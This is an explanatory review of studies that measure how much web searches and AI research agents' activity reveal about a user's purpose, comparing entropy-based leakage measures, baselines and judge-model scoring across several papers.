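Privacy researchers have mostly chosen the search tasks themselves instead of asking people what they wanted. They write or borrow a task, have a person or program search for it, and test how well an observer who sees only the searches can identify it. They therefore know the right answer, but the searcher often has no further goal behind an assigned task. They also decide which answers the observer may give and how close an answer must be to count as correct. These choices vary so much that success rates from different studies are rarely comparable.

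### Topics and decoys in web search

TrackMeNot, a browser extension that hides a user's real searches among automatic ones, appeared in 2006 after AOL disclosed the search queries of 650,000 users. *TrackMeNot* (Toubiana, Subramanian and Nissenbaum, 2011) describes a redesigned version in which the secret is the set of topics a person searches for. The possible topics come from a public list of 600 that Yahoo used for its user profiles.

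The new design has two levels of protection. At the weaker level, the extension sends decoys only on the user's own topics, so the search engine can learn the topics but not which queries are real. At the stronger level, the decoys also cover other topics. Suppose the search engine knows that a user has three topics, and every set of three is equally likely. There are about 36 million such sets, so the secret has 25.1 bits of entropy, and the weaker level leaks all of it. If the stronger level hides the three topics perfectly among twelve, 220 sets remain possible and it leaks 17.3 bits.

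Toubiana and colleagues consider the weaker level realistic because a broad topic such as "Travel" may reveal little about a person's specific interests. This reasoning depends on how broad the topics are, and it would not hold for a list that included individual illnesses.

Studies also test decoys by checking whether a program can tell them from real queries. According to Toubiana and colleagues, a program that other researchers built to filter out TrackMeNot's queries identified them very precisely, but it also attributed about half of the users' own queries to the extension. In *Distortion Search*, Mivule and Hopkinson (2025) treat a program's failure to separate real queries from dummies as a likely sign of better privacy. But the secret in these tests is whether a query is real, not what the user wants. If all of someone's real queries and decoys are about diabetes, the program may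 fail completely while the search engine still learns the topic.

### One sensitive topic against everything else

Mac Aonghusa and Leith (2016), in *It wasn't me! Plausible Deniability in Web Search*, ask when a user can credibly deny an interest in a topic such as cancer, bankruptcy or addiction. The user lists the sensitive topics, and a catch-all covers all the others. Each topic gets a score:

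score = p(topic | what the search engine has observed) / p(topic)

A score of 1 means the topic is as probable as before, and a score of 8 means it is eight times as probable, which is a flow of 3 bits on the belief-based measure. The highest possible score is 1/p(topic), which is 2 for a topic with a prior of 1/2 and 100 for one with a prior of 1%.

Mac Aonghusa and Leith's follow-up, *Plausible Deniability in Web Search* (2017), illustrates the idea with a secret that has only two values, one sensitive topic and everything else. Deniability fails when the sensitive topic becomes more likely than not. How many queries this takes depends on the prior. For example, if each revealing query is three times as likely to come from someone interested in the topic as from someone who isn't, each one triples the prior odds that the user is interested.

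| Prior for the sensitive topic | Queries needed to pass 50% | Probability after those queries | Flow (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 75% | 2.9 |
| 1% | 5 | 71% | 6.2 |
| 0.1% | 7 | 69% | 9.4 |

The user loses deniability in every row, but the search engine's belief has moved much further in the last row than in the first.

When Mac Aonghusa and Leith tested Google Search, three to five revealing queries were enough to defeat deniability for every topic they tried. They couldn't see what Google had inferred about the user, so they inserted fixed probe queries into each session and examined the adverts that came back, usually two or three per probe. This method assumes that Google shows adverts matching the interests it infers, so it would miss a leak if Google inferred an interest but didn't advertise to it.

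A two-valued secret leaves out every distinction within the sensitive topic. Someone who searches for cancer may be a patient, a patient's daughter or a medical student, and may care more about hiding which of these they are than about hiding the topic. It also leaves out the differences among all other topics, which share the second value. If the search engine infers that a user is planning a divorce, this counts only as learning that the user isn't interested in cancer. But the analyst has a complete list of the secret's possible values and an explicit prior, which most of the later studies of AI agents lack.

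### Agents that search on a user's behalf

A research agent is an AI system that takes a question, runs its own web searches, reads the results and writes an answer. In the studies below, the observer is an outsider, such as a search provider or a network operator, who sees some of this activity. If the user's purpose affects the activity only through what the user gave the agent, then by the data-processing inequality, an outsider's success in inferring that purpose is evidence that the agent had the information too. An outsider's failure doesn't show that the agent lacked it.

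Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, define the purpose as the prompt that the user typed. The observer sees which websites the agent visits and when, but not the pages or the search terms, and writes a guess at the prompt. The researchers used 20 test prompts from each of three public collections of search tasks, and scored the guesses in several ways. For one collection, the same set of guesses received these average scores:

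| Scoring rule | Average score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Similarity of the two prompts as vectors | 0.492 |
| Similarity as rated by a language model | 0.415 |
| Same high-level task (functional equivalence) | 0.770 |
| Same type of service or source | 0.735 |
| Same subject matter | 0.520 |

For the last three rows, GPT-4 compares the goal, source type and subject of each prompt. Jeong and colleagues summarise the result as recovering over 73% of the functional and domain knowledge in users' prompts. The figure would have been 42% if they had used the language model's overall rating.

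*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,001 research tasks that combine a fictional company's private documents with public web pages. Each task is a chain of questions in which each answer is needed for the next question, and this chain is the user's purpose. The observer sees all the agent's web queries in order and can submit up to two guesses for each question in the chain. Another language model compares the guesses with the true chain and scores them from 1 to 5, with a score above 4 counting as a leak.

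The researchers trained an agent to avoid revealing facts from the private documents and tested it on 344 tasks about a company that was not in its training data. It revealed private facts in 6.5% of runs and its research question in 24.2%. With two other versions of the training, it revealed the question in 27.2% and 35.6% of runs. Questions may be harder to hide than facts, since an agent has to search for something, but the gap between the two rates doesn't establish this because they come from different scoring rules.

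Some agents save time by guessing which searches they will need and sending them early. *Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks about the penalty for ending a lease early. The agent uses the results of its search for tenant law, but not those of its searches for free apartments, eviction law and personal loans. The search providers still receive the unused queries, and could infer from them that the user is in financial trouble.

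Mohammadi and colleagues defined the purpose as a sensitive label from a fixed list, and had a language model act as the observer and pick one label for each task. They ran 30 handwritten tasks three times each. The observer picked the right label 44% of the time when the agent sent only the searches it used, and 97% when it also sent the early searches.

In Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, the observer runs a website and sees which of its pages an agent opens. The purpose is the set of concepts in the user's question, or, over a longer conversation, a profile of the user's attributes and interests. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of guessed items that are right) and recall (the share of true items that the observer guessed):

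F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The average F1 was 0.89 for concepts in 500 questions from the StackExchange question-and-answer websites, and 0.80 for profiles built from 378 conversation turns. But F1 gives the same credit for guessing an obvious concept as for guessing a revealing one. If a question concerns influenza, children and immune response, and the observer guesses influenza, children and vaccines, F1 is 0.67 even though the observer has missed what the user wanted to know.

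### What a lucky guess would score

A secret number avoids these problems. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave language models a random number to keep secret and tested whether an observer could infer it from the models' replies to unrelated requests. Two unknown digits give 100 equally likely values, so any analyst would calculate the same entropy, log₂ 100 or 6.64 bits, and the same 1 in 100 chance of guessing correctly.

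For two of the models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best observer named the number correctly every time, so the min-entropy leakage is log₂(1/0.01), or the full 6.64 bits. But the lowest remaining uncertainty that Fairoze and colleagues measured was 2.06 bits for Claude and 0.54 bits for Gemini, which gives leakages of 4.58 and 6.10 bits.

These figures are compatible because an observer can be right without being certain. The remaining uncertainty is calculated from the probability the observer gives each true digit, and 2.06 bits over two digits corresponds to a typical probability of about 49%. The guess is still right if no other digit has a higher probability. Since a better-calibrated observer might be less uncertain, 4.58 bits is an estimated lower bound on the leakage from Claude's replies, measured by mutual information.

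The studies of purposes provide less to work with.

| Study | Answers the observer can give | Score | Expected score of a lucky guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairoze and colleagues, two digits | 100 numbers | Share correct | 1% |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | A fixed list of labels | Share correct | Share of the most common label |
| Liang and colleagues, questions | Any set of concepts | F1 | Depends on how common the concepts are |
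| Jeong and colleagues | Any text | Similarity | Depends on the prompts and the scoring rule |
| Gurung and colleagues | Several questions in any words | Share scored above 4 | Depends on the tasks, the judge and the number of guesses |

In the last three rows, nobody has listed the possible purposes or given them probabilities, so leakage can't be measured as a drop in entropy or as the observer's improvement over the best guess made without seeing the queries.

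The missing baseline, the score for a guess made with no trace, could be substantial. Jeong and colleagues tested an observer that saw only some of the websites the agent visited. With 2% of the sites, or one or two per prompt, functional equivalence was still 0.345. One site can reveal a lot, but some of this score may reflect what the observer already knew. It had seen five example prompts before guessing, and many search tasks share a general aim, such as comparing options or learning about a subject. If a guess with no trace also scored 0.345, nearly half of the 0.770 would not come from leakage.

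Liang and colleagues also tested a defence meant to make page fetches independent of the user's question. It lowered F1 for questions from 0.89 to 0.39. F1 alone doesn't show whether the remaining 0.39 is mostly leakage or mostly what a well-informed guess would score anyway.

### From a recovery rate to bits

The study of early searches is the easiest of these to convert, because the observer picks from a fixed list. The min-entropy leakage is log₂(recovery rate / V(X)), where V(X) is again the chance of a correct guess beforehand. This formula requires several assumptions:

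- Each task has exactly one right label, and that label is on the list.
- The observer makes a single guess, and the recovery rate is the probability that it is right. With only 30 different tasks, a measured rate of 44% could easily be off by ten percentage points or more.
- Nobody could guess better from the same searches. Otherwise the recovery rate is only a lower limit on the chance of a correct guess.
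- The analyst knows V(X), which depends on how common each label is.

The table applies the formula to both recovery rates for four values of V(X).

| Best guess without seeing any searches, V(X) | Leakage without early searches (bits) | Leakage with early searches (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 0 | 1.14 |
| 25% | 0.82 | 1.96 |
| 10% | 2.14 | 3.28 |
| 1 in 30 | 3.72 | 4.86 |

The first row gives the highest V(X) that fits the assumptions, because seeing the searches can't make an ideal observer do worse. The last row gives the lowest possible V(X), since at least one label must apply to at least one of the 30 tasks. A 97% recovery rate could therefore mean anywhere from 1.14 to 4.86 bits of leakage.

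The difference between the columns is always 1.14 bits, because V(X) cancels:

log₂(0.97 / V(X)) − log₂(0.44 / V(X)) = log₂(0.97 / 0.44) = 1.14

So an analyst can estimate how much the early searches add without knowing the prior, even though the total remains unknown. Mohammadi and colleagues report this kind of comparison using their measure, inference advantage, which is the increase in the probability of recovering the label. The advantage is 0.53 here, and calculating it doesn't require a prior either.

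The conversion from recovery rate to leakage fails when the observer guesses badly. In another experiment, a language model planned the searches, and the recovery rate was 49% with no protection. It fell to 4% when the system replaced sensitive search terms with generic ones, and to zero when a local substitute handled the early searches. The formula would convert zero to a leakage of minus infinity. But an observer who ignored the searches and always named the most common label would have been right at least one time in 30, so zero is not the probability that the best possible guess is right.

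Liang and colleagues also ran a smaller test with a fixed list of four topics. A page offered the topics to an agent, one of which matched what the agent was looking for, and the observer identified the right one in 93.8% of the trials that produced a signal. If the topics were equally likely, the min-entropy leakage is log₂(0.938/0.25), or 1.91 bits out of a possible 2. If the observer could have guessed the topic correctly 70% of the time without the signal, the leakage is only 0.42 bits. Mutual information also depends on how the errors are distributed. With equally likely topics, it is at least 1.57 bits, and exactly that when the errors are spread evenly over the three wrong answers.

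A study of users' occupations shows how a sample can introduce a prior. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, sorted occupations into 12 groups and tested whether an observer could infer a user's group from the AI agents they used. The right group was among the observer's three best guesses for 73.9% of 3,306 simulated users and 69.1% of 49 real participants.

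If the 12 groups were equally common, three random guesses would succeed 25% of the time, and the 73.9% success rate for simulated users would correspond to log₂(0.739/0.25), or 1.56 bits of leakage. If the three largest groups contained half of the users, guessing those three would succeed 50% of the time, and the leakage would be 0.56 bits. The simulated users came from 551 occupations, with an average of six users each. If every occupation had exactly six, a group's prior probability would depend on how many of the listed occupations belong to it, not on how many people work in them.

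### Letting a model decide what counts as the same purpose

Fixed lists would make all these results easier to convert, but they would exclude much of what people want from a research agent, because a researcher probably could not list every possible research question in advance. A similarity score or a judge model can compare any two descriptions, including those of purposes nobody anticipated. It can also ignore differences in wording, as grouping by meaning does, and give partial credit for a close guess.

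Leakage theory can accommodate such scores by using a judge's ratings of how well each guess matches each true purpose as the gain function. The observer's average score after seeing the searches then replaces the recovery rate. The analyst still needs the best average score possible without the searches. This can be estimated without listing any purposes, for example by showing the observer the searches from a different, randomly chosen task and scoring its guess against the original task.

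For the prompts that Jeong and colleagues studied, the scores with 2% of websites visible can roughly substitute for this baseline. These scores are probably higher than the true baseline, since even one website reveals something.

| Scoring rule | All websites | 2% of websites | log₂ of the ratio (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity as vectors | 0.492 | 0.238 | 1.05 |
| Rating by a language model | 0.415 | 0.095 | 2.13 |
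| Functional equivalence | 0.770 | 0.345 | 1.16 |

Even with a baseline, the leakage for the same prompts varies by a factor of two depending on the scoring rule, because each rule measures leakage to an observer who values guesses as that rule scores them. The ratio also depends on where the scale starts. On a scale from 1 to 5, like the one in MosaicLeaks, the worst guess still scores 1, so no observer can improve its score by more than a factor of five.

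The scoring rule also affects how effective a defence appears. When Jeong and colleagues had the agent run one decoy prompt alongside the real one, the vector similarity and the functional score both fell by 21%, but the language model's rating fell by 54%.

The main objection to judge models is that they divide the possible purposes into groups that nobody has written down. When a judge accepts a guess as matching the true purpose, it treats the two as the same value of the secret. Suppose the operators of the molecule designer want one of 100 equally likely products, in ten families of ten, and their queries reveal only the family.

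| What the judge accepts as a match | Right before the queries | Right after the queries | Min-entropy leakage (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact product | 1% | 10% | 3.32 |
| Any product in the same family | 10% | 100% | 3.32 |
| Any chemical product | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The queries are the same in every row. A study that reported only the rate after the queries would find a small leak with the first judge and a complete leak with the other two, even though the observer gains nothing with the last judge. An analyst who uses a fixed list has to choose one of these divisions openly, whereas a judge model's division depends on its instructions and training and may not be consistent from one pair of purposes to the next.

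Jeong and colleagues argue that vector similarity gives high scores to vague, wordy guesses, and that a judge's single rating depends on how the instructions are phrased and doesn't show what the guess got right. Their separate scores for task, source and subject are more informative. But GPT-4 also assigns those scores, so they still depend on which descriptions it rates as equivalent.

In one of their examples, a user asks to compare digital nomad visas in Italy and Spain. They count the guess "How do work visas differ across southern Europe?" as a successful reconstruction, because an agent would visit similar government websites for both. This scoring makes sense if the observer wants to sell relocation services, but not if the user is hiding from an employer a plan to move to Spain, because the guess doesn't reveal that plan.

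Replacing the model that acts as both observer and judge can also change the result. Gurung and colleagues replaced theirs with Claude Opus 4.7 and repeated part of their evaluation on 100 tasks, for leaks of private facts but not for research questions.

| Agent | Runs that leaked, original model | Runs that leaked, Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.3% | 52.0% |
| Trained only to do the task well | 49.7% | 75.7% |
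| Trained for the task and for privacy | 7.3% | 14.3% |

The ranking of the agents didn't change, which is good evidence that such scores can be used to compare designs. The absolute rates are much less certain. They may have risen because Claude guessed better, accepted looser matches, or did both. Gurung and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether people would agree with the leakage labels.

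A language model judge can also miss information that is present and so score the leakage too low. Fairoze and colleagues tested whether an assistant's routine replies revealed 15 yes-or-no facts about a user, such as health conditions. They measured the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms, which is zero for random guessing. A judge model scored 0.058, while a model trained on the same assistant's replies scored 0.319. The judge looked for facts that the text stated or implied, while the trained model could also use patterns that no reader would notice. An observer that has watched one agent work on thousands of known tasks might likewise recover purposes from queries that look uninformative to a general-purpose judge.
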